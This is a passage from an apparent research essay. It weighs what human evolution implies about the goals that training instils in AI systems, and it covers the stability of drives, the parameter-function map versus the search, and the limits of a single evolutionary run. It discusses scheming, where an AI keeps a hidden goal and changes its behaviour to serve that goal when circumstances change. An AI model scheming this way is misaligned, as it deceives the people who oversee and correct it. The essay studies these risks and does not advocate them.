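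On this view, people should be compared with the specific traits that selection favoured, such as the desire to have sex, have children and protect them. Most people still have these desires. In a 2022 study, 78% of respondents had or wanted children. Limiting the number of children is not new, either. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, Bugos and McCarthy (1984) recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. If human drives have lasted through so much change, an AI consistently selected for one trait during training might keep it even more reliably.

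Defenders of the original analogy reply that it depends on a change in the effects of human drives, not in the drives themselves. A taste for sugar now harms people's health, and the desire for sex now leads to fewer births. They add that machine learning can also involve a moving target, since a program that learns Go by playing other versions of itself has to abandon tactics once its opponents learn to defend against them. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow, because both sides accept that behaviour can drift away from its original purpose in new conditions. The optimists deny only that human history shows it drifting beyond recognition.

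The stability of human drives is not reassuring about scheming in particular, because a schemer's goal could survive a change of circumstances just as a saint's could. The schemer would then start to behave differently because different behavior would now serve the same goal.

### If the map matters more than the search

A commenter on Soares's post asked whether supporters of the analogy would trust it less if the parameter-function map turned out to affect inductive bias more than gradient descent does. They should, at least as a guide to which goals training produces. The analogy rests largely on natural selection and gradient descent being similar searches, and this similarity matters little if the search hardly affects the outcome. The two maps are also very different, so a goal that is common under one could be rare under the other. A genome affects behaviour through proteins, growth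 and a lifetime of learning, while a network's weights affect it through layers of arithmetic.

The more basic lesson, that selecting for a result need not produce a desire for it, would still hold. It requires only that more than one goal can lead to the result.

If the map matters most, the best evidence about networks with directly evolved weights comes from networks of the same architecture trained by gradient descent, because both have the same map. If the search matters most, the best evidence comes from other populations that evolve by mutation and selection, such as the simulated RNA molecules and self-assembling tiles, for which researchers have measured how often each outcome occurs. Humans are a poor guide in either case, because their map is different and mutation and selection never acted directly on the connections in their brains.

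Another participant in the discussion argued that even a little knowledge of deep learning makes the evolution analogy redundant. This is less convincing for large networks with evolved weights, because there is so little direct evidence about them. But population genetics is a better substitute for that evidence than human evolution is, because its predictions depend on quantities a developer can measure, such as population size and mutation rate.

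### A single run

Supporters of the analogy often stress that human evolution is the only known search process to have produced a general intelligence. That makes the example hard to ignore, but it also limits what anyone can infer from it. Suppose some share of all the intelligent species that could evolve have goals other than genetic fitness. Observing one such species rules out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only shares below 5%. Likewise, observing one intelligent species that doesn't scheme against natural selection is compatible with up to 95% of possible intelligent species doing so.

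The billions of people alive today don't enlarge the sample, because they share an evolutionary history and nearly all of their genes. Other animals add some evidence that drives can differ from the selection criterion, since many of their instincts evolved separately. But they provide no evidence about scheming, because none of them understands selection.

We could learn more from the single run of evolution that produced humans if every run led to the same result. If Carlsmith is right that evolution depends on its path, a different history could have produced intelligent creatures with quite different goals. Researchers who evolve networks can repeat the search from many starting points and count the results, but they have not yet done so with networks capable of scheming.
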